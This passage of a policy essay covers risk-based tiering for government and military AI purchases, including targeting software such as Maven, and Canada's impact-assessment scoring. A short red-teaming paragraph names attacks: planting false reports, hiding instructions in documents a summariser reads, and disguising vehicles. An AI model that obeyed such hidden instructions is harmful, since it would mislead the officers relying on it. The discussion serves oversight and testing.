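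A waiver is therefore harder to get than a downgrade, even though a waiver may remove only one practice and a downgrade removes all seven. An office that finds the appeals process inconvenient can more easily argue that its tool is not a principal basis for any decision than get a waiver. Reviewers should look closely at any downgrade that follows a discussion of waivers.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices for their high-impact uses. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. NIST's voluntary framework has no comparable sanction. The gaps Brookings found in agencies' risk information concerned 2025, before the deadline. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the uses agencies have since fixed or switched off.

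### One category where there used to be two

Vought's memo replaced Young's (2024) *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which divided the uses that needed special care into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Vought merged the two into "high-impact". A single category is simpler, particularly for medical software that might threaten both a patient's health and their access to care. But the label no longer shows which kind of harm to expect, and the remedies differ. For example, an appeal may help a rejected applicant but can't undo an injury from an industrial robot.

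Young also required agencies to publish yearly totals of the AI uses they did not have to list individually, such as the Defense Department's, and to report how many of these affected rights or safety. Vought has no equivalent requirement, so the public now learns less about military uses, even ordinary administrative ones.

The memo covers the military departments, although people often treat it as a civilian rule, so it most likely applies to purchase B when the Pentagon hires accountants. It does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, which other policies cover. This exclusion probably removes most weapons and targeting tools, including purchases D and E, even though the list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes attacks that could seriously injure people. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact test and the minimum practices, though Vought encourages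 them to adopt the practices. The memo also excludes most basic and applied research and a few bodies such as GAO and the Federal Election Commission. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so the memo doesn't cover a hand-written points formula for ranking applicants, and EU law probably doesn't either.

Newer federal documents may refer to "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use the new term. For now it refers to the same technologies, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing documents.

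### A single line or a graduated scale

Suppose the seven practices for a high-impact use take 40 reviewer-days and reviewing any other use takes two. An office can then save 38 days with one written determination that its tool isn't high-impact. If the agency instead had four tiers, taking 2, 10, 22 and 40 days, moving a tool down one tier would save 8, 12 or 18 days. Offices would gain less by staying just below any one boundary, and a reviewer who misjudged a borderline case would do less damage. But with three boundaries instead of one, more purchases would be borderline and open to dispute, and an office that argued its tool down from the top tier to the bottom would still save 38 days.

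The single federal line appears to create pressure in both directions. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* criticizes agencies for being "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who has the opposite worry that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without an agency counting it as high-impact, in which case the minimum practices don't apply. Other duties, such as privacy law and veterans' preference in hiring, still apply, but they don't include an AI impact assessment.

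A single threshold is useful to outsiders because OMB can attach a deadline to it and researchers can count how many uses each agency puts above it. They couldn't do this with the two air forces' tiers, because the same forecaster is in tier 2 at one and tier 3 at the other.

Vought calls the seven practices an "initial baseline" and encourages agencies to develop their own, so an agency could keep the federal line as a minimum and add tiers on either side of it. A ranking tool that narrowly avoided the high-impact label would still need a test on hidden data and a reviewer from outside the personnel office. Among high-impact tools, one that helps decide who gets parole could face more testing than one that shortlists summer interns.

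## Intelligence and targeting support: what the schemes leave uncovered

The table shows how the four schemes treat the five purchases when armed forces are the buyer. The EU column applies to a European buyer, and the last column to an American one.

| Purchase | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act | NIST framework | US high-impact test (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Spare-parts forecaster | Not a weapon | Outside if its use is purely military; otherwise covered but not high-risk | Buyer sets the tier | Covered, but rarely high-impact |
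| B. Candidate-ranking tool | Not a weapon | High-risk when it ranks civilian staff | Buyer sets the tier | High-impact, unless officials judge every application for themselves |
| C. Intelligence summariser | Not a weapon | Outside | Buyer sets the tier | Almost certainly outside |
| D. Targeting tool | Outside on the usual reading, because a person selects each target | Outside | Buyer sets the tier | Almost certainly outside |
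| E. Loitering munition | Senior review if it searches an area; exempt if an operator picks each target | Outside | Buyer sets the tier | Almost certainly outside |

A ministry that buys the ranking tool (B) has to test it, train its operators and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. None of the binding schemes in the table imposes comparable duties on an army that buys the targeting tool (D), even though D's errors can kill people. NIST's framework covers D too, but it is voluntary.

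The US test excludes national security systems, which by statute include those that serve intelligence work or the command of forces. That definition doesn't cover routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, logistics and personnel management. So A and B usually stay under the civilian rule, even inside the Pentagon, while C and D fall outside it. These gaps don't reflect a judgement that targeting tools are low-risk.

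Other rules still apply to D. Commanders must obey the law of war however they find their targets, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Military Standard 882E comes closest to a sorting rule, because its index sets a minimum amount of analysis. But under that standard, D doesn't need approval from the three senior officials who would have to approve an area-search munition.

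### From an intelligence report to a strike

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that recommends targets. The paper is right that the two raise different problems, but a headquarters that owns both will probably connect them. D would then use any error in C's summary as evidence for its ranking.

Suppose an informant reports that a warehouse "may" hold rockets and that he last saw it in the spring. C shortens this to "warehouse holds rockets". D reads the summary, finds the informant's original report in the database, and treats the two as separate sources that agree.

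Suppose one in five such warehouses holds rockets, which is odds of 1 to 4, and an informant is three times as likely to report rockets when they are there as when they aren't. His report raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If D counts the summary as a second, independent report, it multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. A headquarters that displays only candidates above 60% would then show the warehouse to an officer because the software counted the informant's report twice.

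| Step | How an error enters or passes through | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and informants feed a database | A record is old, or the source was guessing | A date on each record, and a rule that someone rechecks old ones |
| C summarises the reports | The date or the "may" drops out, or a warning disappears | An analyst who opens the original |
| D ranks possible targets | It misreads an image or counts a source twice | A trail from each score back to the original sources |
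| Analysts and lawyers check the target | They rely on the same database | New imagery, or a separate register of schools, hospitals and other protected places |
| A commander approves the strike | Time is short and the display shows only evidence in favour | Enough time to refuse, and evidence that D did not select |
| Staff assess the damage | The software misjudges the result and proposes another strike | An assessor who did not plan the attack |

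A well-run headquarters has most of these checks, but their value depends on how independent they are. If an analyst and a lawyer each miss one bad target in ten, for unrelated reasons, one in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same targets because they are reading the same outdated record, one in ten still gets past both.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System does much of what both C and D do. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current version, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by importance. The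 system also suggests which unit should attack and with what munitions. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The Pentagon's original contract with Palantir for Maven, signed in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record is a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that the status prompts the armed services to organise training and maintenance, which they had neglected. She also thought Maven had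 grown so quickly because it had so little structure around it.

The new status brings money and administrative order, but it isn't a senior review under the weapons directive. Feinberg also moved responsibility for authorising the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop how the transfer would work, citing operations security.

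Public evidence about performance is thin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, reports that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These accuracy figures are a poor guide to the present system because AI has improved a great deal since then. Even with better models, though, a team a hundredth of the size has far fewer people who might notice something odd about a target.

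### AI in the 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the fixed targets long before the war, so officers may not have reviewed them as quickly as US forces struck them.

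Officials have publicly confirmed that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop notes that he named no system. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more specific at a Palantir conference on 12 March. He said that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" and let a commander go from identifying a target to acting on it in one program.

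The claim that AI proposed targets in large numbers rests on anonymous sources. They told the Washington Post that Maven, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*). Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was only one part of the system. By May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had turned to OpenAI and others. Officials have not said how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, or how many of its proposals officers rejected. The rejection rate would especially help a buyer judge how much influence such a tool has.

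### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

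It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. According to Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. But officials told the Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. The Pentagon had not finished its investigation in mid-July, when the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter requesting the complete report and a plan to prevent similar errors.

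Whatever part AI played, the case shows how checks on a target can fail together. Semafor reports that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who worked from the old data and didn't compare recent images with earlier ones had little reason to doubt the target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". If they are right, the people who were supposed to be the safeguard overrode the software's warnings. A buyer of D should therefore ask whether an officer can approve a target without clearing such a warning.

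### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations about targeting software concern Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said that one system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack, while another, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war, and the army knew from a sample check that it was wrong about one time in ten. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

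If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. Checking everyone on the list would take one officer a little over 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each.

The Israeli army disputed the account, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it described in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly by giving recommendations to a human researcher. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that year that a machine used in the 2021 fighting in Gaza had generated 100 targets a day, compared with the 50 a year staff had once found.

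Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Lavender because the evidence is anonymous testimony on one side and an official denial on the other. But even the army's description would not by itself put the system in a low tier. A database that cross-references sources and supplies names to analysts has a lot of influence if they spend 20 seconds on each name, and very little if they redo the investigation. The disagreement that matters for tiering is about what the analysts did with the names, and a purchase file should record in advance what they will be expected to do.

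### The 2024 US framework and its missing successor

For about 19 months the United States had a rule that covered much of this area. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security alongside a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. According to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks.

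Several of the framework's entries bear directly on C and D. The framework banned using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained people oversaw the estimates. It also banned intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. The high-impact list included using AI to classify a person as a suspected terrorist and using it as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis. A system like the one the Israeli officers described would have been high-impact.

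An agency could still have argued that C was never the "only means" because an analyst read each summary before sending it on. D, which ranks vehicles and buildings, did not match a listed use as closely as Lavender would have. It would probably have met the general definition, which covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that put safety at significant risk. But an agency could dispute how much the output influenced those decisions, as civilian agencies can with hiring tools.

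On 5 June 2026 the White House rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a replacement. They do not appear to have published one by early December, three months after the deadline. They may have issued a policy without releasing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

The White House wants the replacement to be as consistent as possible with the civilian high-impact rules, "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters followed that closely, D would almost certainly count as high-impact, since it can affect people's lives and its output is often the main reason for considering a target. Some civilian practices would need adapting. For example, an army can't offer an appeal to the people it plans to attack. Testing before deployment, an independent reviewer and a named person who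 accepts the risk would carry over easily.

The Pentagon's own bodies for responsible AI do not fill the gap in the meantime. According to a GAO report described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's strategy were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Despite these shortfalls, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that it had released almost no details of the contracts.

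### Britain's approval by risk

Britain's Ministry of Defence takes a different approach in JSP 936, its internal rulebook for dependable AI. The rules cover AI throughout the ministry, including software unconnected to weapons, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, traces the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" to the rulebook's November 2024 version.

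JSP 936 is the closest existing model for tiering C and D by consequence. Its rules apply whether or not the software is a weapon, so a project team can't avoid them by pointing out that a person selects the targets. But the team's own view of the risk still affects who approves the project, so a team that underestimates the risk could keep the decision at too junior a level. The word "appropriate" is also as open to interpretation in the UK rules as in the US ones.

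### Whether targeting software is a weapon

CSIS, a Washington research institute, would bring targeting software under the weapons directive. It points out that the directive's definition depends on what a system can do, and software that combines sensor feeds, assigns a target to a drone and decides when it should strike is selecting and engaging targets, even if the explosive is on the drone. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, so the software that coordinates them affects far more attacks than any one munition. A rule that covers the drones but not this software would leave the targeting decisions unreviewed.

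This argument is persuasive for software that commands weapons. It is less persuasive for D, because CSIS's proposed definition still covers only systems that work "without further intervention by a human operator", and D waits for an officer's approval. Elsewhere the institute suggests covering any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording would cover D, but it might also cover the summariser and a good part of the supply chain, and three senior officials would have to review all of it. The institute also wants to avoid delay. It wants the Pentagon to begin experimenting with autonomy now and to learn from exercises.

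The Just Security article recommends keeping the directive's definitions and updating them. Soldiers, contractors and diplomats already know the existing terms, and governments have argued over autonomous weapons for more than a decade partly because they mean different things by the phrase. A new American definition would add to the confusion. The article acknowledges that AI already advises on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon, and that it is unclear how the definitions would classify software agents that plan operations. It calls for the Pentagon to specify which systems belong in which category.

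Clearer categories would help a programme office, but they wouldn't settle how much scrutiny a tool needs. An update could make clear that D isn't a weapon and still leave it with no senior review.

The third position is that the law already holds someone responsible. According to Global Security Review, Army doctrine gives the commander final approval over targeting, after analysts have verified the intelligence and lawyers have reviewed the strike. The rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and taking precautions apply whether or not a computer produced the target. Delay can also lead to deaths, because an enemy that recovers between strikes can go on killing, and a force that waits two years for better software spends those years choosing targets more slowly and perhaps less accurately. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, supports keeping accountability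 with people in the chain of command. But in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he doubts whether anyone will trust the present White House to put that into practice.

Command responsibility is indispensable, and a purchasing label should not weaken it. But it is a poor substitute for testing because it works mainly after the harm, and commanders can answer only for what they could reasonably have known about the tool. It also depends on records. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. The argument about speed applies more to checks on individual strikes than to a review before purchase, which delays a tool's arrival once but does not slow each strike.

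A buyer doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end, because the directive doesn't stop a programme office from examining D as thoroughly as it would examine E.

### The tier for C and D

D belongs in the top tier when scored by consequence and influence, at index 1 under Military Standard 882E. C's index of 2 assumed a separate channel for urgent warnings and a second headquarters reading the same reports. If D takes in C's summaries, officers must also be able to see the original reports behind each proposed target. Without these safeguards, a commander who has to act at once on a summary relies on C alone, and C also belongs at index 1.

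Someone who wants a lower tier for D could argue that its errors are less serious or that it has less influence. The first argument works only if D's use changes, for example if its licence is limited to exercises. Restricting D to vehicles isn't enough, because vehicles carry people.

The argument about influence needs evidence, at a minimum, that the approving officer has information that did not come through D, such as fresh imagery, and that there are enough officers for the busiest days. A headquarters that expected 340 proposals a day, the average rate of US strikes on Iran, and promised 20 minutes for each would need about 113 officer-hours daily, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. If each proposal got only a minute, one person could review them all in under six hours. The staffing plan is therefore a good test of whether the headquarters can keep its promise.

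Finally, the defender must show that officers reject bad proposals. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that ordinary model tests reveal little about how people use AI under pressure in a military hierarchy. A better test would plant known errors among realistic proposals during an exercise. If 59 errors were planted and officers caught them all, the buyer could be 95% confident that officers miss fewer than one in 20 such errors, at least in conditions like the exercise.

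Even if a defender proved all this, D would move only from index 1 to index 2, and the programme could skip just the analysis of the code.

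## Setting the evidence, testing and contract terms for each tier

Once a purchase has a tier, the programme office needs to know what to ask of the vendor, the testers and the approving official. The table lists four proposed general tiers, each adding to the requirements of the one before. Purchases with index 1 under Military Standard 882E go in tier 4, index 2 in tier 3, index 3 in tier 2, and index 4 or 5 in tier 1. That puts the parts forecaster (purchase A) in tier 2, the candidate-ranking tool and the intelligence summariser (B and C) in tier 3, and the targeting tool and the loitering munition (D and E) in tier 4.

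| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor documents | Product description and known limits | Test results and sources of training data | Full technical file, with past failures and changes | Access to the model itself for government engineers |
| Who tests | The programme office | The programme office, on data the vendor hasn't seen | Testers from outside the programme office | An independent test organisation |
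| Test conditions | Ordinary examples | A large sample of past cases | Surges, missing data, minority groups and busy users | Field trials and deliberate attacks |
| Approval | Office manager | Head of the programme | Senior official outside the programme | One of the organisation's most senior officials |
| Human review | Users report errors | Staff check a sample every month | Someone with independent information decides each serious case | Exercises with planted errors show that reviewers catch them |
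| Monitoring | Once a year | Monthly | Weekly, with alerts for unusual results | Continuous |
| Power to stop use | Office manager | Any supervisor | Any reviewer; the approving official decides on a restart | Any operator; staff have rehearsed working without the system |

The human-review row doesn't fit the area-search version of E, because nobody reviews its individual targets. For that version, the review has to cover the commander's decision to release the munition, and the field trials have to show that the munition stays within the limits the commander set.

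### What the extra requirements buy

Documents are easy to get if the contracting officer asks for them in the solicitation, and they help testers decide where to look. For example, if the technical file for the ranking tool shows few applicants over 50 in the training data, the testers can include more of them in their tests. Access to the model is harder to get, mainly because some vendors will refuse it, which leaves the office with fewer bids to choose from.

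An outside tester has less reason to worry about the programme's deadline. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives one to three months as an example timeline for an expert review. Under the guide, reviewers should have at least five years' relevant work experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and hold a security clearance or be able to obtain one. For a small purchase, the delay may burden the office more than the reviewer's fee.

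Human review is usually the largest expense because the office pays for it for as long as it uses the system. One Canadian department estimated that interviewing 400 job candidates in person would take more than 400 hours. Testing an automated interviewer might take that many hours once, but an office that also promised to interview every candidate in person would spend them in every hiring round and lose most of the saving that justified the purchase. EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, advises organisations to match human oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people is high and lighter ones elsewhere.

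Senior approval takes little of the official's time, though preparing the file and waiting for a decision can take weeks. It gives the decision to someone who can refuse and must answer for the result. The power to stop using a system helps little without an alternative, so a depot that relies on the forecaster should keep a few people who can order parts by hand.

### Canada's duties at each level

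Canada has the fullest working example of a scheme like this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels and sets duties for each. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only supply a score or a summary to an officer who makes the final decision. It also covers pilots that affect real people. The directive isn't limited to AI, so it would cover a hand-written points formula for ranking applicants, which the US and EU rules probably don't.

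Purchase B is covered because the guide lists résumé screening as an example. Purchase A isn't, because ordering parts doesn't decide anything about a person's rights. The directive applies to the civilian defence department but not to the Canadian Armed Forces. It also doesn't cover national security systems, but the government encourages departments that use them for administrative decisions to comply as far as security allows.

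The table gives the main duties in the 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Tell people about the system in plain language | Also publish how it works | As level III |
| Explanation | Publish a general one | Give reasons to anyone refused a benefit or service | As level II | As level II |
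| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the directive requires testing for bias, monitoring and telling people how to challenge a decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability. A draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring notice and an assistant deputy minister's approval even at level I, and letting people override the system at every level. A Canadian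 buyer should check the current text for each duty.

Peer review is probably the most useful duty to copy. In a typical case, data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry reviewed a model that the immigration department (IRCC) had built to streamline eligibility checks for some work permits. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* covers the department's impact assessment as well as the model. Under the government's guide, reviewers first confirm the project's impact level, and they should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies in its assessment answers. However, projects at level I get no peer review, so no reviewer checks the level of a system wrongly placed there.

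### A score just above the edge

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a questionnaire to set the level. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum: up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

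Suppose a department scores the ranking tool at 88 points. That is 52% of 169, just inside level III, so a human has to make the final decision and the deputy head has to approve the tool. The department also earns 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% threshold of 61.6, so it deducts 15% from the score. That leaves 74.8 points, or 44%, which puts the tool at level II. Under the 2023 text, the tool could then reject applicants without direct human involvement, and the deputy head wouldn't have to approve it. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and the tool would stay at level III.

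Because the deduction is a percentage, it has the largest effect on high scores. It moves raw scores of 26% to 29% from level II to level I, scores of 51% to 58% from level III to level II, and scores of 76% to 88%, half of the level IV band, down to level III. Systems that drop out of level IV no longer need the second expert or the ministers' approval.

One real case falls close to the boundary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which wrote the directive, bought a pilot from an outside company, Knockri, to score recorded job interviews, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot, which was to cover about 350 candidates, show a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 28, at level I.

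An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, which appear to have applied to the pilot. If so, the raw score was 26%, which is level II. The mitigation score was 80.4%, barely enough for the deduction that lowered the final score to 22%. With one mitigation point fewer, the pilot would have stayed at level II and needed an outside expert's review and a notice to candidates.

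The Secretariat had reasons to think the risk was modest. It planned to have a human resources adviser review every candidate, whatever the score, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment or challenge the result. But 15 of the 37 mitigation points came from audit trails and logs, which help people trace an error afterwards but don't make it less likely. They are therefore a poor reason to drop an independent review.

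PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes another federal system that was rated higher, an assistant that helps the government's pay staff clear old cases. Its raw score of 54 fell to 46 after the deduction, but it stayed at level II and so needed a peer review. The department explained that staff can correct a wrong pay transaction later. It seems odd that this tool gets more outside scrutiny than one that scores people for jobs.

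### What a points total hides

Part of the problem is that the questionnaire adds unlike things together. In the current version, the 20 questions about impact on people and the environment carry 52 points, while the questions about data carry 55. A decision with the worst possible impact score and no other points would reach only 31%, or level II. A real project would score some points elsewhere, but the questionnaire still has no minimum rating for catastrophic harm like the one in Military Standard 882E. In the interview pilot, data questions supplied 16 of the 33 raw points, while the five questions about harm to rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment each supplied the minimum of one.

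Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a buyer who has investigated less can end up with a lower level. Anyone borrowing the questionnaire should instead score unknown answers high until the answers are known.

Canada's method still has an advantage over a private judgement, because the same answers always produce the same level and departments have to publish the results. An outsider can redo the arithmetic on the interview pilot and dispute individual answers, which is rarely possible with an American or European buyer's file. A public buyer could keep the published questionnaire and add a rule that no deduction or total may take a system below the minimum tier for its worst plausible harm.

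### How many trials a claim needs

Tiers 2 to 4 call for testing, and the number of trials should depend on the claim the buyer wants to rely on. For example, a buyer needs 3,000 error-free trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

If a system's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that would still produce *n* clean trials at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

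| Claim about the failure rate | Trials with no failure | Trials if one fails | Checking time for the clean run, at five minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 | 5 hours |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 25 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 250 hours |

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed error rate requires ten times as much checking. Checking a parts forecaster takes little effort because a computer can compare old forecasts with the parts the depot later used. For the targeting tool, an analyst has to establish what was in each image.

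A system also has to be much better than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 200 uses meets a limit of 1%, but has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance. A buyer who thinks allowing no failures is too strict can plan for 475 trials and allow one, but must decide this before testing starts. If a vendor can take the 300-trial test five times, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has nearly a one-in-four chance of passing at least once.

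The bound applies only to the population the buyer sampled. If 30 of the 300 test applicants for the ranking tool belong to a minority group, a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 1% overall but only below 10% for that group. In hiring, people may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The Treasury Board Secretariat planned to have people independently rate a sample of the interviews, then check whether the tool agreed with them as closely as human raters usually agree with each other. That is a sensible baseline, but a tool could agree closely with the raters because it repeats their prejudices.

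### When the arithmetic stops working

Similar trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The targeting tool might, for example, be tested on 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 drone flights. Images from one flight share the same weather, camera and landscape, so the tool tends to get them right or wrong together. If results from the same flight have a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 images therefore provide about as much information as 275 independent trials, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below about 1%, rather than below 0.1%.

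Conditions can also change after the test. Suppose the tool fails 1% of the time in the conditions the testers sampled, but a tenth of its real work happens in snow, where it fails 20% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. More trials without snow would make the buyer more confident in the 1% figure, which is too low.

An adversary makes the problem worse by choosing the cases the system faces. If a certain pattern of netting makes a truck look like a rocket launcher, or the reverse, the pattern might appear in none of the 3,000 trials but on every truck a month later. The failure rate then changes with what the enemy has learned.

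Red-teaming addresses this by having skilled people try to make the system fail. They might plant false reports for the summariser, hide instructions in a document it will read, or disguise vehicles from the targeting tool. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives engineers something to fix. But finding nothing is weak evidence that the system is sound, because the result depends on the attackers' skill and how long they had. The office should record the red team's time, access, methods and results, and let it test the system again after each major change.

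In a field trial, real users try the system on their own networks and with their real workload. Field trials produce far fewer cases than laboratory tests, so they reveal little about rare errors, but they are useful for showing how people and the system fail together. For example, a laboratory test can measure how often the targeting tool misreads an image, but only an exercise will show that officers stop opening the full video after the third hour.

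The upper tiers need all three, but a tier 2 forecaster may need only the sample of past cases, because nobody is trying to deceive it and its errors show up in monthly orders.

### Contract terms by tier

The table gives contract terms for each tier, including the rights that testers need after signature. The time limits are suggestions.

| Term | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
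| Use limits | Name the intended use | List excluded uses; decide the tier again before any new use | Limit use to the places, users and conditions tested |
| Test access | A trial account, with the right to keep and share results | The buyer and outside reviewers may test every released version | Testers may also attack the system on government equipment |
| Logs | The buyer can export records of use | Record the input, output, version and human decision in each case | Also record the original sources behind each output; the government holds the logs |
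| Model changes | Notice on release | 30 days' notice and a test copy | No change without approval; the approved version stays available |
| Incident reports | Within 30 days | Within five days, including relevant faults at other customers | Within 24 hours |
| Exit | The buyer gets its data back | Data in a usable format, and help with the handover | Also a working copy or a rehearsed replacement |

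Canada's 2023 text has good wording for test access. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test every released version when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to bring in outside reviewers. The department must also keep a copy of each version. Keeping copies may be impractical for a large model that runs only on the vendor's computers. The contract could then require the vendor to preserve the approved version and let the buyer query it.

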